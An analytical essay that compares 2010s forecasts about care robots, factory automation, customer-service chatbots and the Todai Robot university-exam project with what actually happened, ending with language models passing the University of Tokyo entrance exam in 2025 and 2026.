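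Pepper and Paro, the other two robots in Wright's study, didn't have to lift anyone, but they still created work. Pepper led exercise sessions, but a carer had to stand beside it and copy its movements before residents would join in. One resident grew so attached to Paro that she refused to eat or go to bed without it. Wright studied only one home, and another might have managed better. Still, the national figures are consistent with his findings, since transfer aids and communication robots are the types buyers most often abandon.

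### Did robots replace carers?

The 2015 strategy forecast that nursing robots would reduce the number of care workers needed. The best evidence comes from Eggleston and colleagues, who studied how robots affected staffing in the homes surveyed in 2017. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, since a home may buy robots because it cannot find staff.

They therefore used subsidies as an instrument, meaning something that makes homes more likely to adopt robots but doesn't otherwise affect how many people they employ. From 2015, prefectures could use a central fund to help homes buy robots, typically by paying half the price, up to 100,000 yen. They divided the number of subsidised robots each prefecture planned for 2017 by its number of nursing homes. This ratio averaged 0.21 and ranged from zero to 1.16 across prefectures.

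The calculation has two stages. The first predicts whether a home has a robot from the prefecture's plan and from the characteristics of the home and its area. One extra planned robot per home raised the chance of adoption by about 43 percentage points. The second stage relates staffing to this predicted adoption:

log(staff) = a + b × (predicted adoption) + controls

The simple comparison showed about 4% more care workers and 7% more nurses in homes with robots, though the difference in care workers could easily be due to chance. With the instrument, robots led to 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and about 26% more staff overall. All the growth was among non-regular staff, who have temporary, flexible or part-time contracts. The estimate for regular staff was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to say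 that keeping staff was a problem.

The size of the effect is a reason for caution. The study reports the coefficient b as a percentage change, which is accurate only when b is small. For non-regular care workers b is 1.06, which the study reports as roughly a doubling, but e^1.06 is about 2.9, which means the number of workers would nearly triple. The average home had about 12 such workers, and it is hard to believe that a few machines, most often bed sensors, led a home to hire about 20 more.

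Part of the explanation may be that the survey counts employees rather than the hours they work. If a home replaces one full-time carer with two part-timers, its headcount rises while the amount of care stays the same. The study acknowledges that the effect on full-time-equivalent staffing may be neutral. Its revenue figures are consistent with this, because homes with robots did not take in significantly more money, and without more revenue they would struggle to pay for a quarter more working hours.

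The method has other limits. Its results describe homes that bought robots because of a subsidy, and other homes may behave differently. It also fails if prefectures that planned many robots helped homes to hire in other ways. The researchers found no notable differences between the labour markets of prefectures with and without subsidies, and they controlled for other staffing grants, but no check can rule out such help. The survey draws a new sample each year, so the researchers couldn't compare the same home before and after it bought a robot. Because the main estimates treat every robot alike, they don't separate the effects of lifters and sensors. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* says the researchers could confidently isolate the causal effect, a stronger claim than the study makes.

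Related studies support the direction of the result more than its size. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston) followed homes over several years and again found that employment rose with robot adoption, though it shows only a correlation. The increase was largest for non-regular care workers and for adoption of monitoring robots. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021), an earlier version of the subsidy study, also found lower monthly wages for regular nurses, so a lighter workload may have come with lower pay.

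None of this supports the expectation that robots would replace carers, and the ministry's own data are evidence against it. Only 3.3% of the services using monitoring devices had cut their night staff, although 36% had reduced regular rounds. Since 2024 the ministry has let some private care homes run with slightly fewer staff if they use technology well. Its working-hours figures for the 2024 financial year include just eight such homes.

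Demand for carers has kept growing. Japan had about 1.7 million care workers in 2012 and 2.15 million in the 2022 financial year, and health ministry slides from June 2026 put the need at 2.4 million in 2026 and 2.72 million in 2040. *2025年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (Mizokawa, 2026), a survey of welfare corporations in late 2025, found that 64% of special nursing homes were short of staff, by 5.5 people on average. About 65% employed foreign workers, compared with 16% of the nursing homes in the 2017 sample. The samples differ, but foreign staff have clearly spread much faster than lifting machines.

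### Humanoid carers in 2026

The 2015 strategy forecast humanoids well. It accepted that engineers might one day build a robot that could carry a person and work almost like a human carer, but predicted that nursing homes would be unable to afford one. It called on developers to make cheap machines with few functions instead.

Humanoid carers were still prototypes in 2026. The best known in Japan is AIREC, the Waseda University robot that rolled a man onto his side in a 2025 demonstration. It weighs about 150 kg, and its developers said that year that it might be ready for care homes around 2030 and would cost at least 10 million yen. That is about 18 times the price of an average transfer aid. The Chinese company Unitree began selling a much cheaper humanoid in 2024, for about $16,000, but each of its arms can carry only two or three kilograms.

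## Factories without workers

A factory is an easier place for a robot to work than a nursing home, partly because the owner can rebuild the room around the machine. In the mid-2010s, forecasters predicted how many robots factories would buy far more accurately than how few people would still work in them.

### Robots forecast and robots installed

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counts new industrial robots every year and forecasts sales three years ahead. Its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (2016) forecast that 414,000 robots would be sold in 2019 and that 2,589,000 would be at work by the end of that year. According to the IFR's *Record 2.7 Million Robots Work In Factories Around The Globe* (2020), 373,000 were sold and about 2.7 million were at work. The IFR had also expected almost 40% of the new robots to go to China,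 and 38% did.

The federation's earlier forecasts were too cautious. Its *Executive Summary* (2013) forecast sales of 191,800 robots in 2016, but more than 300,000 were sold. A little of the gap arose because the 2013 figures left out robots made in China, but Chinese makers sold only about 20,400 robots in 2015, and the forecast was more than 100,000 too low. Robohub's *IFR predicts 15% industrial robot growth through 2018* (2015) reported that the federation now expected around 400,000 sales in 2018, which was nearly right. The federation then became too optimistic. Its *Foreword* (2018) predicted more than 600,000 sales in 2021, a level the industry didn't reach until 2025. *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) was closer for 2022, but its estimate for 2019 was 13% too high, even though that year was already three-quarters over.

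The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, made the forecast that looked furthest ahead. It projected shipments of more than 500,000 robots in 2025 in its baseline scenario and more than 700,000 in its aggressive one, according to Consultancy.uk's *Robots will perform 25% of industrial work by 2025* (2015). The federation counted just over 600,000, according to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

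| Forecast made | For | Forecast | Actual | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR, 2013 | 2016 | 191,800 | just over 300,000 | 1.6 |
| IFR, 2015 | 2018 | about 400,000 | 422,271 | 1.1 |
| IFR, 2016 | 2019 | 414,000 | 373,000 | 0.9 |
| IFR, 2018 | 2021 | over 600,000 | about 517,000 | 0.9 |
| IFR, 2019 | 2022 | 583,520 | about 553,000 | 0.9 |
| BCG, 2015 | 2025 | over 500,000 to over 700,000 | just over 600,000 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

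BCG also expected 4 million robots to be at work in 2025, and the federation now reports 5 million. The federation estimates its figure from past sales and an assumed working life, because nobody counts the robots still in use.

BCG was less accurate about how the robots would be divided among countries. In *Industries and Economies Leading the Robotics Revolution*, Zinser, Rose and Sirkin expected China, the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea to take around 80% of shipments over the decade. In 2025 the five took 81%, but the American share, which BCG had expected to approach 20%, was about 6%, and China's was 59%.

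The federation's predictions about how factories would use robots were weaker too. In 2016 it forecast a breakthrough by 2019 for collaborative robots, which work beside people without a safety fence, but they made up 4.8% of the robots installed that year.

China also set a target of 150 robots per 10,000 factory workers by 2020, up from 49 in 2015. The International Federation of Robotics (2016) calculated that this would take 600,000 to 650,000 new robots. Chinese factories installed roughly 700,000, and the federation reported 246 per 10,000 for 2020 and 470 for 2023. But in 2026 the federation gave China's figure as 166. The number of robots had kept growing, so the federation must have counted far more workers than before. China had about two million robots in 2024, which at 166 per 10,000 implies about 120 million factory workers. With that many workers in 2020, the figure would have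 been about 80, and China would have missed its target by nearly half.

### Japan's sales targets

Japan's 2015 robot strategy, which set the failed sales target for care robots, also set larger targets for other robots. According to the Cabinet Secretariat of Japan's *Executive Summary*, the government wanted the market for manufacturing robots to double from 600 billion yen to 1.2 trillion by 2020, and the market for non-manufacturing robots to grow twentyfold, from 60 billion yen to 1.2 trillion. The Nation Thailand's *Japan plans robot revolution* reported that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had already given both targets to the new robot council, so the council began its work with them.

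Japanese companies produced industrial robots worth a little under 800 billion yen in 2020, about two thirds of the target. The pandemic explains only part of the shortfall, since they had produced about 910 billion yen's worth in 2018, a boom year. In 2022, two years after the deadline, they passed a trillion yen, which was still short of the target. Exports make up most of these totals, so if "market" meant sales inside Japan, the shortfall was much larger.

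Abe's target for non-manufacturing robots was never realistic, because it required a Japanese market about as large as the whole world's in 2020. The target was 1.2 trillion yen, worth about $11 billion when he announced it. The federation estimated 2020 world sales of service robots at $6.7 billion for professional machines and $4.4 billion for household ones, including vacuum cleaners.

The Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization had some warning of this. Its strategy mentions the view that robots are far worse than people at recognising and handling varied situations, so nobody should expect dramatic improvement in the medium term. The strategy also aimed to turn cars, household appliances, phones and houses into robots by adding sensors and AI. If the government had counted all these products as robots, it would have met its sales target easily but learned nothing about robots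 from the figure.

### A million robots and an "unmanned" workshop

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, employed about a million people in 2011, most of them in China. That July its chairman, Terry Gou, said the company had about 10,000 robots and would have 300,000 the next year and a million within three years, according to International Business Times' *Foxconn plans to use 1 million robots in 3 years*. A year later MIT Technology Review (2012) described the plan as "up to" a million robots, a target that any smaller number would also meet.

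In CoRo Blog's *The truth about Foxconn's Foxbot industrial robots*, Ilian Bonev, a robotics professor in Montreal, pointed out that manufacturers had built about 2 million industrial robots in half a century and that about half still worked. Gou was therefore promising to double the number of working robots in the world in three years. According to Chinese reports, Foxconn had only 30,000 by September 2012. In NTU-iCeiRA's *The Road to Million Army of Robots*, the Taiwanese roboticist Ren Luo objected that each robot needs at least ten engineers, so a million would need ten million. Luo's estimate is too pessimistic, because engineers can reuse one robot's design or program in thousands of others. But Foxconn did need many more trained technicians, and it had only recently picked 28 technical schools to teach people to run its machines.

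In 2016 a Foxconn manager said the company had about 40,000 robots, 4% of the million it had aimed to have by 2014. The whole of China did not have a million industrial robots until 2021. Early in 2015 newspapers quoted Gou as saying that robots would do 70% of assembly work within three years, but in June he told shareholders that he meant 30% within five. A local official said in 2016 that a Foxconn plant in Kunshan had cut its workforce from 110,000 to 50,000, but Foxconn still recruits tens of thousands of temporary workers when a new iPhone comes out.

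In May 2015, China Daily reported that Everwin, a maker of phone parts also known as Changying, was building a "zero-labor" plant in Dongguan, a manufacturing city in southern China (Zheng, 2015). Its chairman expected 1,000 robots to replace at least 90% of front-line workers, but the plant would still employ technicians and managers, fewer than 200 in all.

The part already running was a polishing workshop with 60 robot arms on ten lines, each watched by three people, according to Oneindia's *China sets up first unmanned factory*. The work had needed 650 people and now needed 60, and the general manager hoped to reduce that to 20. Three people per line makes 30 at a time, so the 60 probably worked in two shifts. IEEE Spectrum traced the story to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, and warned readers that it depended on that newspaper's claims.

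Two years later Javelosa and Houser (2017) retold it as recent news, describing the workshop as a whole factory that had once needed 650 people to make mobile phones. They gave a 250% rise in productivity, where IEEE Spectrum had given a rise in production of over 250%. Neither figure is very believable if the workforce fell from 650 to 60. If production rose that much, each person made about 38 times as much as before, and if output per person rose that much, total output fell by two thirds.

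Polishing is repetitive and dusty, so a 90% cut in that one step is plausible. A Carl Zeiss lens factory in China is probably closer to ordinary automation. According to a news report on Sun Yat-sen University's website, the factory had 440 workers in 2012 and 370 in 2015, while annual output rose from four million lenses to five million. Output per worker therefore rose by about 50%, and about five in six jobs remained.

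### A quarter of which tasks?

BCG forecast in 2015 that robots' share of manufacturing tasks would rise from around 10% to around 25% by 2025. Its analysts judged which tasks in 21 industries robots could take over, then compared the hourly cost of a robot with projected wages in 25 exporting countries. They said industries usually speed up automation once a robot is 15% cheaper per hour than a worker.

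BCG's summary gives the forecast as a quarter of all tasks. But Zinser and colleagues limit it to a quarter of the tasks "that can be automated", as does the press release on EDACafe, *Takeoff in Robotics Will Power the Next Productivity Surge in Manufacturing*. Consultancy.uk's headline omitted this limit and gave the figure as 25% of industrial work.

Nobody measures the share of tasks that robots perform, so the forecast has no exact score. A rough calculation does rule out the broader reading. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) puts the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 factory workers. If those robots did a quarter of all the work, each would do as much as

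(0.25 ÷ 152) ÷ (0.75 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 22 people.

Everwin's general manager, who had reason to give a high figure, said that each robot arm replaced six to eight workers. If each robot replaces seven people, robots do about 10% of factory work today. The narrower reading of BCG's forecast, which counts only automatable work, could still be close to right, but only if well under half of factory work is automatable. BCG put that share at 85% or more in the industries that use the most robots.

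BCG also expected robots to raise output per worker by 10 to 30% by 2025, on top of other improvements. American factories, which BCG counted among the fast adopters, produced about as much per hour worked in 2024 as in 2014.

Zinser and colleagues at BCG named picking up single pieces of cloth and lining them up for a sewing machine as the biggest hurdle for robots in making clothes. They expected robots to do only 1 to 5% of the tasks in textile factories by 2025.

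### Shoes and cars

In December 2015 Adidas announced the Speedfactory, an automated shoe plant in Ansbach, Germany, and it later opened another near Atlanta. Each plant employed about 160 people. Adidas wanted the two plants to make about a million of the around 400 million pairs it sells each year, and to make them close to customers so that new designs could reach shops in weeks. In November 2019 it said it would close both plants and move some of the technology to suppliers in Vietnam and China.

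Soft material was one difficulty for robots. Fabric sags and stretches when a gripper lifts it and lands in a slightly different shape each time, so a robot repeating a stored movement puts it in the wrong place. Adidas partly avoided this problem by redesigning the shoe. Machines knitted the upper and fused reinforcing strips onto it with heat, whereas workers in Asia sewed separate pieces together. This method suited running shoes but not leather shoes with rubber soles, which have to be joined differently. People still threaded the laces, and in 2017 the chief executive, Kasper Rorsted, said that no technology existed for that job.

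Switching to a new model was another problem. If setting up the machines costs €50,000, that adds 10 cents a pair over 500,000 pairs, but €10 a pair over 5,000. A line of experienced sewers can switch with some practice and a few new patterns. The Speedfactory was supposed to make small batches of fashionable shoes quickly, so each set-up cost would be spread over few pairs.

Tesla tried to automate much more of a car plant than its rivals did. In July 2017 Elon Musk predicted that the company would be making 20,000 of its new Model 3 cars a month by December. It made 2,425 in the entire fourth quarter. The worst trouble came in making battery packs and in final assembly, not in welding and painting. The company tore out a complicated network of conveyors meant to bring parts to the line. A robot meant to place fibreglass mats on battery packs kept failing to pick up the fluffy material.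 Engineers then found that the car was no noisier without the mats and stopped using them.

Final assembly is hard to automate partly because small errors add up. If five parts are stacked and each can be 0.5 mm out of place, the last can be 2.5 mm out in the worst case, or about 1.1 mm (0.5 × √5) if the errors are independent and partly cancel. A robot that drives a bolt along a fixed path may then miss the hole or damage the thread. A worker feels the bolt jam, backs it out and tries again. Cameras and force sensors help a robot do the same, but they add cost and more things that can fail.

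Breakdowns also add up. If 100 machines stand in a row with no stock of half-finished parts between them, one stoppage halts the whole line. If each machine works 99% of the time, the line runs only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. If each works 99.9% of the time, the line runs about 90%. A new line rarely starts out that reliable, and Tesla was installing thousands of new machines at once.

In June 2018 Tesla added an assembly line in a tent, with far more manual work. At the end of that month the company reached 5,000 cars a week, half a year late. Musk had already admitted that the excessive automation was his mistake. Tesla later made its cars easier for machines to build. From 2020 it cast the rear underbody of the Model Y in one or two large pieces that replaced about 70 parts, which left far fewer joints to weld.

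### What runs without people

Some production lines run with nobody on the floor, and a few did so long before 2015. At Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, robots have built other robots since 2001, unattended for weeks at a time. Machine shops load metal blanks in the evening and collect finished parts in the morning. In large chip plants, carriers on overhead rails take wafers from one machine to the next. These lines all handle rigid or enclosed material and rarely change what they make.

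The number of workers also depends on what counts as part of the factory. In 2017 the steelmaker Voestalpine opened a rolling mill at Donawitz in Austria, where 14 people make 500,000 tonnes of wire a year. About 300 others work around the mill, in jobs such as shipping and running the site's railway.

Many of the newest examples are in China. In 2024 Xiaomi opened a plant in Beijing that can make about 10 million phones a year. The company says the production lines can run day and night with the lights off, though technicians still maintain and adjust the machines. In Chinese car plants, as elsewhere, robots do nearly all the welding, while people fit wiring, seats and trim and inspect the finished car. Officials counted more than 30,000 "smart factories" in 2025, but a plant can earn that label with connected machines and software while employing thousands of people.

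Most of China's new robots go to industries that work with rigid parts. Of the 354,000 robots the country installed in 2025, 254,000 went to electronics, cars, and metal and machinery, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

Factory work as a whole has not disappeared. The federation's latest figures imply that China still has about 120 million factory workers, and the United States had slightly more factory workers in 2025 than in 2015. The federation has long argued that robots and jobs grow together, and in 2016 it pointed out that American carmakers and their suppliers had added 230,000 jobs since 2010 while buying robots. But the industry was recovering from a deep recession then and would probably have hired even without the robots.

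### Humanoids in factories

Robot makers now hope humanoids will take over the jobs that fixed arms cannot do. Estimates of worldwide shipments in 2025 range from about 13,000, by the research firm Omdia, to about 18,000, by IDC. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of the humanoids did not go to production lines. Many buyers were laboratories, universities and entertainment companies, and others were centres where people steer the robots to record scarce training data.

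Factory trials have been small. The American company Figure tested its humanoids for about 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where they put sheet-metal parts into a fixture for welding. Figure says they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. UBTech, which supplies humanoids to Chinese car plants, said in January 2026 that its machines were 30 to 50% as productive as people at tasks such as stacking boxes. Such robots could still be worth buying if they were cheap and worked through the night.

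Tesla has missed another forecast with its Optimus humanoid robots. In 2024 Musk expected more than a thousand of them to be working in Tesla's factories in 2025, but in January 2026 he said they were not yet doing a significant amount of work there.

Paid use of humanoid robots began in a Georgia warehouse, where the logistics company GXO has paid Agility Robotics since 2024 for robots called Digit that carry plastic crates. In early 2026, after a year's trial, Toyota's Canadian subsidiary agreed to rent seven Digits to unload crates of parts at a car plant.

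## Conversation and reading: office chatbots and the University of Tokyo entrance exam

Some forecasts in the 2010s expected language software to improve sooner than it did. Gartner, an American technology research and advisory firm, expected machines to take over much of the conversation between companies and their customers by 2020. In 2011 a team in Tokyo set out to build software that would pass Japan's hardest university entrance exam by 2021. The team gave up in 2016, and software built by others passed in 2025.

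### Gartner's 85%

The best-known of these forecasts is that by 2020 customers would manage 85% of their relationship with a company without dealing with a human. Subramaniam (2017), who worked for a seller of customer-service software, wrote in *6 best practices for thriving in the 'post-human' customer service age* that Gartner had stated this "recently". The forecast was at least six years old by then, as it comes from a brochure for a 2011 Gartner event. A blog post from May of that year, The Mighty Copywriter's *In the Year 2020* (2011), has a version in which corporate buyers deal with their suppliers without meeting a salesperson, because they do their research online. That version doesn't involve chatbots, and it was published before Apple put Siri on its phones in October 2011.

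The forecast of 85% is believable for some industries if every online order and bank balance check counts as dealing with a company, but it failed badly if only solved problems count. In Gartner (2019), only 9% of customers reported solving their issues completely by self-service. Gartner (2024) found that self-service fully resolved 14% of issues, and only 36% of those that customers called very simple. Nearly three quarters of customers had used self-service at some point, so many of them tried a machine before turning to a person.

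Gartner's shorter-term forecasts were also too bold. Gartner (2015) expected that by 2017 only a third of customer service interactions would still need a human. But according to destinationCRM's *Gartner Customer 360 Summit Day Two*, Gartner analyst Hung LeHong warned that companies would "never be able to automate entire relationships".

In October 2016, Gartner (2016) forecast that by 2020 people would do 30% of web browsing sessions without a screen, by speaking to devices such as Amazon's Echo. The forecast was wrong. In 2020 people mostly used smart speakers to play music, set timers and hear the weather. A more famous line from the same conference, that the average person would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse, became the headline of TechCentral.ie's *By 2020, you’ll talk more to machines than a spouse*. The line isn't in Gartner's press release, and according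 to CMO's *Gartner’s 10 strategic predictions for 2017….and beyond*, the analyst Daryl Plummer said it "somewhat tongue in cheek", so it would be unfair to score it like the browsing forecast, which was serious.

### How a scripted chatbot worked

Facebook opened its Messenger app to outside chatbots in April 2016, and companies rushed to build them. For a typical bank chatbot, designers listed the requests it should recognise, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card, and wrote perhaps twenty sample sentences for each. When a customer typed a message, a classifier compared it with the samples and gave each request a score. If the top score passed a threshold, the program ran the script for that request, which prompted the customer for any missing details and put them into a prewritten reply. Otherwise, it displayed an apology and a prompt to rephrase.

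Suppose a customer writes that a cash machine in Lisbon has kept her card and that she flies home tonight. She wants to know how to pay for a taxi to the airport, but the classifier gives "report a lost card" the highest score, so the script cancels the card and posts a new one to her home. A bank clerk would see what she needed at once, but the program has a script for it only if a designer anticipated it. Designers can keep adding scripts, but each new one covers a rarer request than the last, and all of them need updating when the bank changes its products.

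This work was slow and expensive. Gartner (2022) wrote that large projects could take years as companies built and adjusted one call flow after another. It estimated that integration would cost $1,000 to $1,500 per agent and expected organisations with at least 2,500 agents to be the first to adopt the technology. The smallest of these would therefore pay at least $2.5 million before saving anything.

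Facebook's own assistant, M, relied on human staff to finish what its software couldn't. The software alone had a reported failure rate of 70%, and Facebook closed M in January 2018, according to The Register's *Low AI rollout caused by dumb, fashion-victim management* (2018). According to the same article, chatbots did well at replacing the phone menus that tell callers to press 3 for sales, which, like scripted chatbots, have a short list of destinations.

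### What customers did with them

The Register also reported that Gartner still expected conversational software to handle 20% of customer service interactions by 2020. In 2022, Gartner estimated that AI automated about 1.6% of the interactions that human agents would otherwise handle. The two figures may have slightly different denominators, but that would not explain a twelvefold gap. In February 2018, Gartner made a more modest forecast that a quarter of customer service operations would use chatbots by 2020. This was much easier to meet because a company only had to have a chatbot, however few interactions it handled.

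Gartner (2023) surveyed 497 customers and found that 8% had used a chatbot in their latest contact with customer service. Only a quarter of those users said they would use it again.

Large language models have brought customer service closer to Gartner's forecast, but only through tools outside the companies' own websites. In a survey of 3,566 customers in early 2026, Gartner (2026) found that use of company chatbots had not changed significantly since 2022, and that customers were about three times as likely to take a service problem to an outside AI tool as to a company chatbot. If company chatbots still have a share of around 8%, outside tools have about a quarter. On a generous reading, AI now handles the 20% that Gartner expected by 2020, but this came about five years late and mostly from firms other than the one the customer needed help from. Only 27% of customers said they would try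 a chatbot again after a bad experience (Gartner, 2026).

Gartner therefore expected too much of language software, unlike the experts in Japan's survey, who predicted that software that converses naturally would go on sale in 2030. The claim that forecasters always underestimated language software is wrong about the firms that sold advice on it.

### A different solver for each subject

The mathematician Noriko Arai started the Todai Robot Project at Japan's National Institute of Informatics in April 2011. "Todai" is short for the University of Tokyo's Japanese name, and despite the word "Robot", the project was essentially only software. Its official targets were a high score in the national multiple-choice exam by 2016 and a pass in the University of Tokyo's exam in 2021 (National Institute of Informatics, 2013). The 2021 target referred to the Japanese fiscal year, which runs to the end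 of March, so the deadline was March 2022.

According to *The impact of A.I. on education* (Arai and Matsuzaki, 2014), applicants to the University of Tokyo first took the national exam, then called the Center Test, in seven subjects. They needed about 80% to go on to the university's own written exam, which covered four subjects. Arai wanted to find out which intellectual skills people would still be better at than machines, so that schools could teach them. Attempting the exam was partly a way to measure what machines could do, so a failure would also be informative.

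The robot that took the exam was a collection of programs with almost nothing in common. Universities and companies formed a team for each subject, and the best result in each subject counted as the robot's, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016).

The history solver answered questions by looking things up. Most history questions require judging whether a statement is true, and a search engine is bad at showing that something is false. One method removed a name from the statement, searched for the name that best filled the gap, and marked the statement false if that name differed from the original. It was right 65% of the time.

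The mathematics solver translated the Japanese text into a logical formula and then simplified it by algebra. For example, the question "For which c does x² + 2x + c = 0 have a real solution?" becomes the formula "there exists a real x such that x² + 2x + c = 0". A procedure called quantifier elimination removes the x and leaves an equivalent condition on c alone, which is c ≤ 1. The algebra was reliable, so the translation was the difficult part.

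For English grammar questions, the solver counted how often short runs of words occur in a large collection of text and picked the option that made the most likely sentence. Matsuzaki, Yokono and colleagues, who analysed the project's errors, report that it got 47 of 60 such questions right, about as many as the students, but not the same ones. The solver had trouble with sentences in which an early word determines a much later one, which hardly any student got wrong. It did better on idioms that students found difficult but that appeared thousands of times in its text collection.

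The solver for modern Japanese essays relied most clearly on surface resemblance. Given a passage and five explanations of an underlined phrase, it chose the explanation that shared the most characters or words with the surrounding text. With its best settings, one version correctly answered 28 of 40 questions from past Center Tests. With the same settings, it correctly answered 3 of 20 on a preparatory school's mock exams, slightly worse than guessing.

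### The scores

Preparatory schools let the robot take their mock exams each year. Japanese schools report results as a deviation score, in which 50 is average and every 10 points above or below that is one standard deviation.

| Mock of the national exam | Marks | Share of marks | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 387 of 900 | 43% | 45.0 |
| 2014 | 386 of 900 | 43% | 47.3 |
| 2015 | 511 of 950 | 54% | 57.8 |
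| 2016 | 525 of 950 | 55% | 57.1 |

The 2015 jump is partly real, because the mathematics results improved a great deal. But the project also switched that year to another company's mock exam, which far more students took, and a deviation score depends on who else sits the exam.

By 2016 the robot would have had at least an 80% chance of entering 535 of Japan's 756 universities, including some well-regarded private ones. On a mock version of the University of Tokyo's written mathematics exam for science applicants, it solved four of the six problems without human help and scored 80 out of 120. That gave it a deviation score of 76.2, up from 44.3 the year before (National Institute of Informatics, 2016).

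Scores in other subjects had hardly improved. In 2016 the robot scored 95 out of 200 in written English, the same as in 2014, and 14 out of 50 in listening. On a 540-character history essay for the University of Tokyo, it earned 3 marks out of 20. It also had help that students don't get. In 2016 people rewrote the physics questions in a formal notation and corrected the translated mathematics questions. Without those corrections, its two mathematics marks in the national mock exam would have fallen from 70 and 59 to 43 each.

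The University of Tokyo's threshold of about 80% would be 760 marks out of 950, which left the robot 235 marks short. It had gained 14 marks in the past year. The mock papers were harder than the real exam, so the gap was somewhat smaller than it looks, but nobody could expect to close it in five years at that rate.

In November 2016 the team dropped the goal. Arai told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was bad at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". According to Business Standard's *Japanese robot flunks top university entry exam* (2016), the team planned instead to study the skills behind written answers and to bring the robot's stronger subjects up to a standard industry could use.

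### The shoelace question

In the 2017 TED talk *Can a robot pass a university entrance exam?*, Arai gave an example that most people find trivial. Two friends are walking to a bookshop. Nate says that they are almost there and need just a few more minutes. His friend tells him to wait, then says something that the candidate has to fill in. Nate thanks him and remarks that this always happens. The options are that they have walked for a long time, that they are almost there, that Nate's shoes look expensive, and that Nate's shoelace is untied.

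A reader can work out the missing sentence from the lines around it. Nate says thank you, so the sentence must have helped him. "That always happens" means that the problem is a recurring annoyance. His friend asked him to wait, so he should deal with it before walking on. Only the sentence about the shoelace fits all three clues. Business Insider's *A robot did better than 80% of students* reported that the robot chose "We're almost there", although its makers had given it 15 billion sentences to learn from.

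Its method for dialogue questions helps explain why. According to NTT, the telecommunications company whose researchers worked on the English solver, the solver gave each option two scores. One measured whether the speakers' intentions followed a usual order, such as a statement followed by agreement. The other measured whether the mood stayed consistently positive or negative. "We're almost there" does well on both because it is a cheerful statement before a cheerful thank-you. Neither score uses any knowledge of shoelaces or of why people thank each other.

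Better data would not have fixed this. Matsuzaki and colleagues had a person label the intention and mood of every line, then gave the solver these labels in place of its own predictions. On 18 dialogue questions, the solver got 6 right with the human labels and 8 without them, while random guessing would get 4 or 5. Its design left out the information needed to answer the questions. In *Can you beat TOROBO-kun?*, Sugiyama, Meguro and Higashinaka called this information the common sense that humans take for granted and computers don't have.

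Higashinaka (2017), a leader of the English team, wrote that the solver could handle single sentences but not anything longer, and that deep learning had not helped. He blamed a lack of training data for such advanced questions and too little basic research on representing the meaning of a text. He was partly right about the data. There would never be enough exam questions to learn from, but ordinary text turned out to be enough.

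### What replaced the solvers

A network that predicts words can answer the shoelace question without a special method for dialogue. For each option, it estimates how probable the option is after the opening lines and how probable Nate's reply is after the option. The best answer has the highest product:

p(option | opening) × p(reply | opening, option)

"We're almost there" does well on the first factor, but it makes "That always happens" a strange reply. The remark about the untied shoelace is less predictable but fits the reply. The word counts of 2014 covered only a few neighbouring words, so they could not use the clue in the next speaker's line. A large network processes the whole conversation, and its training text includes many stories and chats in which someone is told about their shoelaces.

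The English team itself made the switch when Sugiyama, Narimatsu and colleagues built a solver on XLNet, a network that had learned to predict missing words from a huge amount of text before it was given any exam questions. In 2019, three years after Arai's withdrawal, the solver scored 185 out of 200 on the written English paper of the Center Test, according to NTT. This was nearly double the score at which the team had been stuck. Univ Journal reported that passing the University of Tokyo's exam was still considered difficult, which was fair, since the program could answer only multiple-choice questions in one subject.

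The next step was to build one system for many subjects instead of a separate solver for each. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. It had a million users in five days and, by one estimate, 100 million two months later. By October 2025 about 800 million people used it every week. In the same text box, they asked it to draft letters, explain homework, translate and write programs, tasks for which nobody had written a script.

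### Language models sit the exam

LifePrompt, a Tokyo start-up, gave the University of Tokyo's February 2025 exam to two language models, OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Teachers from Kawaijuku, one of Japan's largest preparatory schools, marked the written answers. The models were scored out of 550, as human applicants are, with 110 points from the national exam and 440 from the written one. Both scored just above the lowest successful mark, roughly 370, for Natural Sciences III, the stream that leads to medicine and is the hardest to enter. The models LifePrompt had tried the year before had failed.

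In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 in the Natural Sciences III exam, while the best successful human applicant scored 453. In the humanities stream that leads to law, it scored 452 against a best human score of 434. Kawaijuku's teachers again marked the answers. The model got full marks in mathematics but only about a quarter of the marks for the world history essays, a kind of question the Todai Robot had also done badly on ten years earlier.

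The university took no part in these private tests. It doesn't publish a detailed marking scheme, so another school's teachers might have marked the essays differently. That could matter for the narrow pass in 2025, but not for a lead of 50 points. In both years the models came out before the exam, so they can't have memorised the answers.

The target was to pass the exam by early 2022, and a model first passed on the February 2025 exam. Three years is a modest miss on a horizon of about eleven years, and smaller than the miss for most robot targets of the same period. The models that passed came from companies that had never set out to pass this exam, rather than from the project.

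Arai's withdrawal is harder to judge. She was right that her team would miss the deadline and that its methods were close to their limit. No language model available in early 2022 would have passed either. But many people took the withdrawal as evidence of what machines in general could not do, and that conclusion held for a little over eight years. The optimistic date from 2011 was a better guide to when a machine would pass than the pessimism of 2016, even though the team knew far more about the problem by 2016.

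### Do the models understand what they read?

Arai had doubted from early on that a machine of this kind could understand anything. "We can't understand machines and they don't understand us," she told Fortune (2013). She attributed the failure to statistical software's inability to grasp meaning, which she thought certain exam questions required. Language models have passed the exam, so either they understand text at least as well as it requires, or those questions can be answered without understanding them.

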